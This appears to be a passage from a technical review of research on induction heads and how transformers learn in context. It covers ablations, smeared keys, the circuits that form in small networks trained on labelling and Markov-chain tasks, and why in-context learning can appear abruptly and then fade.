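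Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, used almost the same measure on more recent models of up to 3 billion parameters. Few-shot performance rose during training, but the score fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

### Smeared keys

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. An ordinary one-layer model cannot form them because a token's key contains no information about the token before it. In the modified models, each head mixes the two keys:

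$$\tilde{k}_j^h = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The model learns a number $\alpha^h$ for each head $h$, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. At 1 the head is ordinary, and at 0 each position has the previous token's key. The researchers called these smeared keys.

In the sequence D A B C A, suppose that the final A gives a score of 5 to a key that comes entirely from A. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.1, nine-tenths of B's key comes from A, so B scores 4.5. The two As score 0.5 each, so B receives 94 per cent of the attention after the softmax. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0.5, B and both As score 2.5, and B receives only 32 per cent. A single layer can therefore perform induction if training makes $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ small enough.

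If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, smeared keys should produce a phase change in one-layer models and might make it happen earlier in deeper ones. If the heads are only one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary keys did not. In the two-layer model with smeared keys, the phase change came earlier than usual.

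The one-layer result helps address the common-cause objection, because combining attention layers can't explain a phase change in a model that has only one. But smeared keys let a head match any pair of neighbouring tokens, which has uses other than induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly increased in-context learning. They presented smeared-key results only for one- and two-layer models, and cautioned against strong inferences about large models, where other mechanisms might contribute.

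Xu, Cheng and colleagues later tested a related design in larger models. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), they let each head mix both its keys and its values with those of the previous token, and proved that one layer with a single head can then perform induction. In their experiments, one such layer learned an induction task faster than a standard two-layer transformer, but the change did not help models memorise fixed three-token sequences. This suggests the benefit is fairly specific to looking things up in the context. They also trained models of 2.9 and 19 billion parameters and reported better performance or faster convergence, but such a general gain cannot show how much in-context learning comes from induction heads.

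### Removing heads one at a time

The ablations are the most direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000, removing one head at a time from the small models at successive checkpoints. They ran a model once and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed at their saved values.

Because the procedure reuses the attention patterns from the first run, the induction head still attends to the right place after a previous-token head is removed. The procedure therefore measures what each head contributes to later values and the output, but not how it affects where other heads attend.

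In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. The method suits these models well because their direct path cannot access earlier tokens, so all in-context learning must come from the attention heads.

For most other heads, ablation increased the in-context learning score. Some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or repetition in the text. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the model can partly compensate by using repetition later in the text, which widens the gap between early and late tokens. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

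The researchers also compared how the losses on the 10,000 tokens changed during the phase change with how they changed when each head was removed. Removing an induction head shifted the losses in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change. However, in the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had a similar effect late in training. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the score from removing the others.

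Olsson and colleagues considered the ablations only suggestive evidence on whether induction heads are the main mechanism in models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer might use the output of two heads but work reasonably well with just one of them.

The researchers did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test takes more compute, so the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A full set would take about 10,000 times as much compute for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 13 million.

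### Heads that translate and match patterns

Instead of running ablations, Olsson and colleagues searched their 40-layer, 13-billion-parameter model for induction heads that did more than copy. They described three, all of which met the definition of an induction head on random tokens.

| What the head does | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
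| Helps to translate | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head was tested on a sentence given in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the earlier word that corresponded to the one that should come next, even when the word order differed. It did not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further, which would also fit its low copying score.

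They tested the third head on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". Each line named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and the number stood for the combination. At the colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right combination. A head that attended to past examples at random would put about 25 per cent there, since the four combinations were equally common. On a line about a January bird, the head attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird" but pairs it with a colour instead of a month.

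Olsson and colleagues suggested two explanations for why the same head both copies literally and matches more abstractly. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, much as repeating an English sentence is a trivial case of translation. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers.

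These examples make the looser rule plausible, but they cover only a few selected heads on a few tasks. They also show the heads' attention and direct effects on the logits, but not how removing a head would affect the model's translations or labels.

### From the mechanism to large models

The known mechanism of induction heads is another reason to think they contribute to in-context learning. An induction head finds a similar case earlier in the text and copies what followed. This is a form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which improves as the number of past cases grows. Induction heads should therefore help more with later tokens, which is what the in-context learning score measures. This argument supports some contribution in models of any size, but it doesn't show how large the contribution is.

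Olsson and colleagues could make a slightly stronger case that induction heads account for in-context learning in two-layer attention-only models, because they saw only one alternative explanation, simple copying heads. One-layer models also have copying heads but still show little in-context learning.

Outside researchers confirmed parts of the mechanism. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported his team's tests on other two-layer attention-only models. Replacing the attention of a previous-token head with perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple rule based on exact matches of one token recovered about 65 per cent, and including matches of two tokens recovered another 10 per cent. In a second comment, Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam reported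 likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models.

The argument about large models depends on their similarity to small ones. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, with a similar rise in the score, a similar turn in its predictions, and new induction heads. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if the mechanism were different in large models, none of these measurements showed any sign of the change.

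One answer is that the measurements were not very sensitive. The in-context learning score is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts text far better. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that large models, which have many more heads, form other kinds of cooperating heads during the same phase change. Above some size, those heads might together account for more of the improvement than induction heads.

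### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded each argument separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and the claim that they contribute most of it. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Evidence | Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the phase change | Some and majority | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
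| Smeared keys | Some and majority | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablations | Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | – |
| Ablations | Majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Heads with abstract behaviour | Some and majority | – | – | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Some | Strong, mechanistic | Strong, mechanistic | Medium, mechanistic |
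| Known mechanism | Majority | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Continuity across sizes | Some and majority | – | – | Analogy |
| **Strongest overall** | Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| **Strongest overall** | Majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The overall grade of "medium" for the majority claim in large models comes entirely from the timing of the phase change. In these models, the checkpoints are furthest apart and the researchers had no ablations to support the correlation. The grade seems generous, given that at most one checkpoint per model falls inside the phase-change window. Later researchers ablated heads in larger models, and *Position* (2026) describes later results as having "deepened and complicated" the link between induction heads and in-context learning.

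## Small transformers trained to label examples from context

With small networks and an artificial task, researchers can compare random seeds and vary one property of the data at a time, which Olsson and colleagues did not do with their language models. The network sees a few images or symbols, each followed by its label, and then has to label one more, the query. If an earlier item was of the same kind as the query, an induction head can copy that item's label, with the item as A and the label as B.

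### Labels from the context or from memory

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model was given eight labelled images before the query. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label of a matching character in the context or memorise every character's label in its weights. They called the second strategy in-weights learning.

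Two tests distinguished these strategies. In one, the context contained two characters that the network had never seen, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so memory was no help and guessing gave 50 per cent accuracy. In the other, the query's character was missing from the context, so only memory could help.

In-context learning was stronger when a character tended to occur several times in the same sequence (burstiness), when there were many characters and each was rare, and when drawings of the same character varied. These conditions also weakened in-weights learning. Most networks had only one of the two abilities, but those trained with a few very common characters and many rare ones had both. Words in many languages have roughly this distribution. These networks memorised the common characters and relied on the context for the rest.

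Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects using random vectors instead of images, and a model with two single-head attention layers followed by a classifier. In-context accuracy jumped when an induction head formed. A simpler model, whose induction head was described by only two numbers, also reproduced the effects. One number set how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and the other set how strongly the second layer matches the query to what the first layer recorded. One explanation Reddy offers is that memorisation and in-context learning race to reduce the loss. Having many classes slows memorisation, burstiness speeds up in-context learning, and whichever strategy first brings the loss close to zero leaves the other with little to learn.

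The induction head did not always form. Before the jump, the network normally learned to guess among the labels in the context. Reddy removed this stage by putting every possible label in every sequence, so this guessing gave no advantage. The network then learned the in-context solution with only two of six seeds.

### Several induction heads for one job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues simplified the task further in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). They reassigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorising them was useless. Each sequence had two labelled images and a query, and the main experiments used 50 images and five labels. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

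The network soon learned to pick one of the two labels in the context, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent, and the network generalised well to new characters and new pairs of labels. All eight heads in the second layer had become induction heads to some degree, since they attended more to the correct label than to the incorrect one.

Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head made almost no difference. Because this test alone could make the other seven heads look useless, Singh and colleagues also switched off every second-layer head except one. Accuracy was about 98 per cent with only the strongest head active, and about the same with only the other seven. The heads are therefore largely redundant for accuracy, but their contributions add up, since the loss fell with each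 head the researchers switched back on.

The extra heads also sped up learning. Networks trained with only one active head in the second layer still solved the task, whichever head it was, but the jump came later.

Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and their connections to the induction heads were many-to-many. One supported three induction heads, another supported two and the third supported only one. The strongest induction head could use any of these three previous-token heads. The other five first-layer heads mainly affected what the induction heads copied. When the researchers removed these five but kept the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34 per cent. By contrast, the induction heads in the two-layer language model of Elhage and colleagues copied directly from token embeddings.

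### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

To find out why the change was abrupt, Singh and colleagues borrowed an idea from optogenetics, a technique in which neuroscientists use light to switch chosen neurons on or off. They held selected activations at fixed values throughout training while the rest of the network learned, a method they called clamping. For example, they forced a second-layer head to attend only to the correct label, so the network only had to learn to copy that label. They applied these clamps to a circuit with one induction head.

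| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much as without a clamp |
| The first layer's part | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
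| The first layer's part and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer's part and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The researchers concluded that three subcircuits probably interact to produce the abrupt change. The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the induction head matches the query against these copies, and it then copies the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

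A toy model shows how smooth parts can produce an abrupt whole. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but single numbers are enough to see the effect. Suppose the network has to learn $a$, $b$ and $c$ so that their product is 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the gradient pushes $a$ upwards with a strength of only about 0.01, because $b$ and $c$ are still small. All three barely change for a long time and then rise together. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, the push on $a$ is $1 - a$, or 0.9 at the start, and $a$ approaches its target exponentially.

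The subcircuits also explained why the jump came later with some data. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, and increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching.

Ablating parts of a trained network shows what it depends on. Repeating the ablation at successive checkpoints shows when those dependencies appear, but the timing can be misleading. Singh and colleagues measured how well checkpoints from ordinary training could copy by giving each one perfect attention to the correct label. By this measure, copying also appeared abruptly, although the network clamped during training learned it smoothly. In ordinary training, the gradient for copying is weak until the head attends to the correct label, so copying develops only after matching. Only a change made during training can show how copying would have developed if matching had already worked.

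Clamping the first layer kept the current and previous tokens separate, which made the second layer's task easier than usual. Freezing a first layer from a network trained with a different seed made the second layer learn much more slowly, because the two networks had used different directions in the residual stream for the same information. The main findings on the subcircuits held in five seeds, so the networks learned the same algorithm even though their parts were not interchangeable.

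The networks could also solve the task another way. When the researchers forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) returned to the task with fixed labels and continued most of their runs to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in the earlier work. Every context contained the query's character, so in-context learning was enough to solve every training example. Even so, it appeared and then gradually faded, while in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so someone tracking only the loss would have missed the fading.

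This transience occurred in networks of different depths. More characters and a moderately skewed frequency distribution delayed it, and moderate L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to prevent it during the runs. Kapl and colleagues later saw the same rise and decline on Omniglot, averaged over four seeds. In-context learning lasted better in networks that reused layers, either by applying the same block repeatedly or by copying trained layers to make the network deeper.

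Reddy saw no transience in the two-layer network and suggested that larger networks might slowly memorise a finite training set. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces transience in a two-layer attention-only network, so size can't be the whole explanation.

They also found that in-context learning gave way to a strategy they called context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network uses memory to choose among the labels in the context, rather than to pure memorisation. Suppose that one character always had the label 24 in training and another always had 25, and the researchers swap the two labels in the context. If the query is the first character, the context implies 25 and memory implies 24. The network answered 25 early in training and 24 later. But if 24 was missing from the context,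 even the fully trained network did barely better than chance.

The two strategies share the second layer. During in-context learning, the two layers form an induction circuit. Later, the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The second-layer heads then attend to whichever label accompanied the query's character in training, and copy it as before. Their weights hardly change in ways that affect behaviour. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved almost exactly as it originally had at each point after the initial plateau. The second-layer heads would no longer pass a behavioural test for induction heads, although the change happened in the first layer.

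Sharing also helps in-context learning to appear. A network trained only on data that required in-context learning got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of the earlier network, taken from the end of that run. Because that layer had once taken part in in-context learning, they repeated the experiment with second layers from a network trained only on the competing strategy. These layers helped only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. With layers taken after the competing strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not emerge at all. Singh and colleagues borrowed the term "coopetition" from game theory for this mix of cooperation and competition.

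Their mathematical model describes it with four vectors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} ={}& \bigl(\lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu\bigr)\,\lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 \\
&+ \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Stars mark target values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector $a$ stands for the first layer's role in in-context learning, $d$ for its role in the competing strategy, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. If $\mu$ is above zero, in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero. In simulations, $d$ had more entries and was slower to learn, so $a$ nearly reached its target and then fell back to zero as $d$ took over.

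If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy stays dominant permanently. The researchers reasoned that in-context learning might be disadvantaged by having to match two different drawings of a character, whereas the competing strategy links the query to a fixed label, so they made the matching image in the context identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. This is good evidence for the model because the experiment could easily have failed.

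*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains transience more generally, as a form of underfitting. Training always pushes a model towards memorising its finite set of tasks, but a simplified version of the memorising solution is close to the general one, so a model that has only partly learned to memorise generalises for a while. This could explain why the general solution comes first, but the account of shared layers gives more detail about which parts of a transformer change.

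### Tasks that copying cannot solve

In all these experiments, the context contained the correct label whenever in-context learning could succeed. In few-shot tasks such as translating a list of words, the model has no answer in the context to copy.

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this problem. Their network had to learn three tasks, each of which assigned 32 labels to 64 classes of items in its own way. It saw four labelled items from one task and then a query item whose class might not be among them, so it had to work out which task applied. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by an MLP.

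Accuracy rose in three steps, and a different circuit formed at each:

- At 30 to 40 per cent, both layers attended only to the query. The network had memorised the possible answers but was guessing the task.
- At about 75 per cent, the first layer attended to the labels in the context, but the network did not use which item each label belonged to.
- At 100 per cent, the first layer joined each item to its label, and the second layer combined these pairs to identify the task.

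Labels can help even without their items. Suppose there are only two tasks, no two classes share a label within a task, and the query's label is 7 in one task and 12 in the other. If 12 is already in the context, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be 7. With four examples and $K$ classes, the wrong candidate appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the network guesses the rest of the time. Its expected accuracy is

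$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 79 per cent for eight classes and 56 per cent for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to these figures. The circuit also tolerates shuffled labels, which may be why language models can lose little accuracy when the examples in a prompt have random labels.

The first layer of the final circuit attaches an item to the label after it, much as the first layer of an induction circuit does. The second layer combines several of these pairs, whereas an induction head retrieves one label. The previous-token step in the first layer may therefore be the more widely reused part of the motif.

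When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose smoothly. One head learned the memory-only circuit and the other learned something like the final circuit, but the second head's attention patterns still changed abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that circuits are forming gradually.

### From labelling tasks to language models

Both these networks and the language models of Olsson and colleagues develop induction heads and improve abruptly. There is less evidence that the finding about three subcircuits holds in larger models, because Singh and colleagues clamped only small networks on one task. Testing it in a language model would mean retraining the model with each clamp, although clamped networks learn faster. If the finding holds, a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads by making copying harder.

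To test transience on data closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. Whenever in-context learning emerged, it later faded, sooner than it had with images. But the task was still to label examples, and the researchers did not train any large language models. They suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language might explain why nobody had yet documented transience there. Kapl and colleagues did train language models, but tested transience only on Omniglot.

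Minegishi and colleagues looked for their final circuit in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model, using prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from labels to their reviews was higher in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was higher in later layers. They expected this order. However, they averaged attention over all the heads in each layer and did not remove any heads, so the pattern does not establish that GPT2-XL uses the same circuit.

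## Small transformers trained on Markov chains

In most of the labelling tasks, the context held one right answer for an induction head to copy, but in ordinary text a word may have had several continuations earlier in the context, and predicting the next word well requires weighing them. Markov chains are a simple version of this problem. In a Markov chain, the probability of each state depends only on the state before it, so the chain is completely described by a table of probabilities with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

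Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 states from Markov chains, mostly with two or three possible states. They drew a new random table of transition probabilities for every sequence, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the context instead of memorising them. Researchers can calculate the best possible prediction for this task and compare the network's predictions with it.

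### Counting what came next

Suppose the sequence so far is a b a b a a b a. The current state is a, and the states after the four earlier a's are b, b, a and b, so counting gives b a probability of 3/4. Four observations are not many, and the best prediction is a little more cautious. If all possible rows of the table are equally likely in advance, the expected probability that state $i$ leads to state $j$ is

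$$\frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ led to $j$ in the context, $N_i$ is the number of transitions from $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. This amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each possible next state. In the example it gives 4/6, or 0.67. The difference from plain counting disappears as the context grows.

The trained networks came close to this prediction by using what Edelman and colleagues called a statistical induction head. This head is part of the usual two-layer circuit, but it estimates a probability instead of retrieving a single token. It spreads its attention over all the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the example, each of the four gets a quarter of the attention, so the head's output is three quarters b and one quarter a.

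### Stages and plateaus

The networks learned this in stages. They first gave every state the same probability, but soon switched to unigram prediction, which uses each state's overall share of the context (3/8 for b in the example). After a long plateau, they changed abruptly to bigram prediction, which uses what followed the current state. All ten seeds went through the same stages, although the jumps came at different times. One-layer networks never got past unigram prediction, even with eight times as much training. When each state depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer learned the task in four stages, while networks with one head per layer did no better than bigram prediction.

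To test whether the unigram stage helps or hinders learning, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on two-state chains in which both states are equally common in the long run, so that unigram prediction is no better than guessing. These networks learned bigram prediction much faster, even when tested on the original chains. Learning unigram prediction first therefore seems to delay bigram prediction. Reddy's labelling network, by contrast, often failed to form an induction head when it could not gain anything by guessing among the labels. Whether a partial solution speeds up or slows down the circuit's formation apparently depends on the task.

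Edelman and colleagues also analysed a minimal model with one matrix for matching states and one list of weights for how far back the first layer attends. For two-state chains, they calculated that the first step of training pushes the matrix towards matching, but the first layer gets no useful signal about the previous state until the second step, once the matching has begun to form.

The calculation also predicts that, for a while, the first layer should attend more to positions one, three or five steps back than to those two or four steps back, although only looking back one step is useful. In a symmetric two-state chain, the correlation between states $d$ steps apart is $\lambda^d$, where $\lambda$ is positive if the chain tends to stay in the same state and negative if it tends to switch. The correlation at three steps has the same sign as at one step, so it gives weaker evidence of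 which kind of chain it is. The correlation at two steps is positive for both kinds, so it can't distinguish them. Real transformers showed the same alternating pattern shortly before the final drop in loss. However, the theory covers only two training steps, and the proof that two can be enough relies on changing the training data between them.

In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) explained the plateaus for dependencies of any length and any number of states. The gradient combines the errors in the network's predictions with how those predictions respond to small changes in the weights. Suppose a network predicts correctly given only the last few tokens, and its response to small changes also depends only on those tokens and the chain. Its remaining errors then average out to zero, and the gradient vanishes. Varre and colleagues constructed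 such solutions in a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that the gradient goes to zero as the sequences become infinitely long and the weights infinitely large. In their experiments, the plateaus lay close to the losses of the shorter n-gram predictors. In practice, sequences and weights are finite, so a small gradient remains and the network can leave the plateau.

### Soft matching and the interpolation of n-grams

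An induction head does plain counting only if it ignores every position that doesn't match. A softmax with finite scores always puts some attention on those positions, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can improve the prediction.

Suppose the head gives a weight of 10 to each position preceded by *a* in the sequence *a b a b a a b a*, and a weight of 1 to the others.

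| Position | State | Preceding state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | b | a | 10 |
| 3 | a | b | 1 |
| 4 | b | a | 10 |
| 5 | a | b | 1 |
| 6 | a | a | 10 |
| 7 | b | a | 10 |
| 8 | a | b | 1 |

The three b's have a total weight of 30 out of 43, so the estimate for b is 0.70 instead of 0.75. With equal weights it would be 3/7, the share of b among these positions. (The first state has no predecessor, so it is left out here. Giving it a weight of 1 would change the two estimates to 30/44, or 0.68, and 3/8.)

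The same estimate is a mixture of two simpler ones. Of the total weight of 43, each of the seven positions contributes 1 regardless of matching, and each of the four matches contributes an extra 9. The result is therefore 36/43 of the bigram estimate plus 7/43 of the unigram estimate:

$$\frac{36}{43}\cdot\frac{3}{4} + \frac{7}{43}\cdot\frac{3}{7} = \frac{30}{43}$$

Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, an old technique in language modelling, also mixes n-grams of different lengths, but in fixed proportions, while the induction head's proportions depend on the context. With only one match among the seven positions, the bigram estimate would get a share of 9/16 instead of 36/43, so the head gives more weight to overall frequencies when there are fewer matches.

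D'Angelo and colleagues generalised this to chains in which each token depends on the previous $k$. Their estimate of the probability that the next token is $m$ is

$$\hat{p}(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M(m)}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_{M} e^{|\beta|_M}\, N_M}$$

Here $M$ is the set of positions, among the last $k$ tokens, where an earlier context matches the current one. $N_M$ is the number of earlier contexts that match at exactly those positions, and $N_M(m)$ is the number of those that were followed by $m$. Each position $r$ has a weight $\beta_r$, and $|\beta|_M$ is the sum of these weights over $M$. $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The terms with $\kappa$ appear only if every sequence begins with a special start token.

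To prove that a two-layer transformer can compute this estimate, they specified all the weights of one that does. The first layer has $k$ heads, and head $h$ copies the token $h$ places back, so each position stores its own token and the $k$ before it. The second layer has a single head, which compares the current context with the stored predecessors at each position and adds $\beta_r$ to that position's attention score for every place where they agree. After the softmax, each agreement multiplies the position's weight. The head then copies each position's token in proportion to its weight. The start token always gets the score $\kappa$ and adds the same amount to every possible prediction. If the $\beta_r$ are very large and $\kappa$ has the right value, the estimate becomes exactly the add-one rule, which gives 4/6 in the example.

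The experiments used five tokens and $k = 2$. In one set of chains, the researchers drew the probabilities for each context independently, which makes additive smoothing optimal. Without a start token, a hand-built model that counted only exact matches did poorly on short sequences, while trained transformers used partial matches and came close to the optimal prediction. With a start token, the transformers instead placed a fixed share of attention on it and again came close to optimal. In the other set, contexts with the same most recent token had similar probabilities. Trained transformers then attended to partial matches even with a start token, and beat every fixed form of additive smoothing. Training only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ was enough for the hand-built model to match them. The learned weight was larger for the more recent token, which makes sense because a match on that token is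 more informative.

The proof applies to a transformer without MLP layers that stores each head's output separately, but a standard two-layer transformer with MLP layers developed the same attention patterns. The estimator also naturally describes the induction heads that compare the last two or three tokens in two-layer language models. It does not cover the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed for large models, because it counts a partial match only when some of the tokens are identical, not when different tokens have similar meanings.

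### Memorising or generalising

A network can't memorise tables that change with every sequence, but it may do so if training uses a fixed set of them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, varied the number of tables, $K$, for chains with ten states. Their two-layer transformers had MLP layers and used four strategies, depending on $K$ and the length of training:

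| | Uses overall frequencies | Uses transitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Generalises** | Predicts each state by its share of the context | Predicts what followed the current state earlier |
| **Memorises** | Identifies the chain from its frequencies and recalls its table | Identifies the chain from its transitions and recalls its table |

Memorising needs less context because recognising one of a few known chains takes fewer observations than estimating a whole transition table. However, memorising fails on new chains.

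The researchers ablated one connection at a time to find the circuits. Both strategies that use transitions begin with pair construction, in which the first layer attends to the previous state and joins it to the current one. The generalising circuit then acts as a statistical induction head, which matches the current state to earlier pairs and reads out what came next.

In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the pairs:

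$$z = \frac{f(s_0, s_1) + f(s_1, s_2) + \dots + f(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat{p} = g(s_n, z)$$

The first MLP layer computes $f$, an encoding of each pair of consecutive states. The average of these encodings, $z$, identifies the chain, and Gibson and colleagues called it a task vector. The second MLP layer, $g$, combines $z$ with the current state $s_n$ to produce the prediction $\hat{p}$. $f$ has to be nonlinear, because the average of a linear encoding would depend only on how often each state occurred, not on which states followed which. When the researchers patched the task vector from chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted according to B's transition table, which confirmed the vector's role.

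Both circuits start with the previous-token step, which supports the idea that this step is the more widely reused part of the motif. When a network moves from generalising to memorising, its first layer still attends to the previous state, but its second layer stops matching. In the labelling network whose in-context learning faded, however, the first layer changed and the second stayed almost the same.

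### Which circuit forms

When trained on fewer than about 94 Markov chains, the network memorises them before an induction head can form. With more chains, memorising takes longer and the induction head forms first. Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the random seed. With 94 chains, some of the 64 seeds tested produced an induction head early, while others had not produced one after 50,000 iterations.

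Gibson and colleagues tested the idea of a race by changing how quickly each circuit was learned. Slowing learning in the induction circuit, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorisation easier by giving the second MLP layer the identity of the current chain raised the threshold tenfold. These interventions are much stronger evidence for a race than the correlation between $K$ and the final circuit.

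The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to reflect the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, an induction head forms but memorisation eventually replaces it. The delay before this happens grows with $K$, and the researchers estimated the second threshold by extrapolating to the $K$ at which the delay becomes infinite. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, the capacity limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and the depth of the MLP that decodes it.

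The reduced model could not form an induction head, but it also learned to generalise when given enough chains and a large enough task vector. Optimal predictions on new chains therefore do not prove that a network contains an induction head.

The researchers also derived how long an induction head takes to form when the supply of chains is unlimited. They used the symmetry between states to reduce an attention-only transformer to a few parameters, two of which dominate: $\delta$, the first layer's preference for the previous state, and $\beta$, the second layer's preference for matches. On the unigram plateau, both grow slowly:

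$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ grows like $\log N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. $F_1$ is positive because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. This tendency has little to do with the final solution, but it pushes the first layer in the right direction. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax amplifies them and the loss drops sharply.

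Since $\beta$ grows faster, the matching begins to form first, as in Edelman and colleagues' minimal model. The slopes also shrink towards zero as $N$ grows, which agrees with Varre and colleagues' result that the plateau becomes flat for infinitely long sequences.

Gibson and colleagues tested two predictions from the equations. First, if the second-to-last state is replaced at random, $F_1$ no longer contributes, and $\delta$ should grow with the square of training time instead of linearly. It did so in the reduced model. Second, the time until the jump should grow as $N/\log N$ when the network trains only on the last prediction in each sequence. This held in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP layer. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a simple form of positional information, and the researchers note that it does not capture some effects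 of more sophisticated optimisers and positional encodings.

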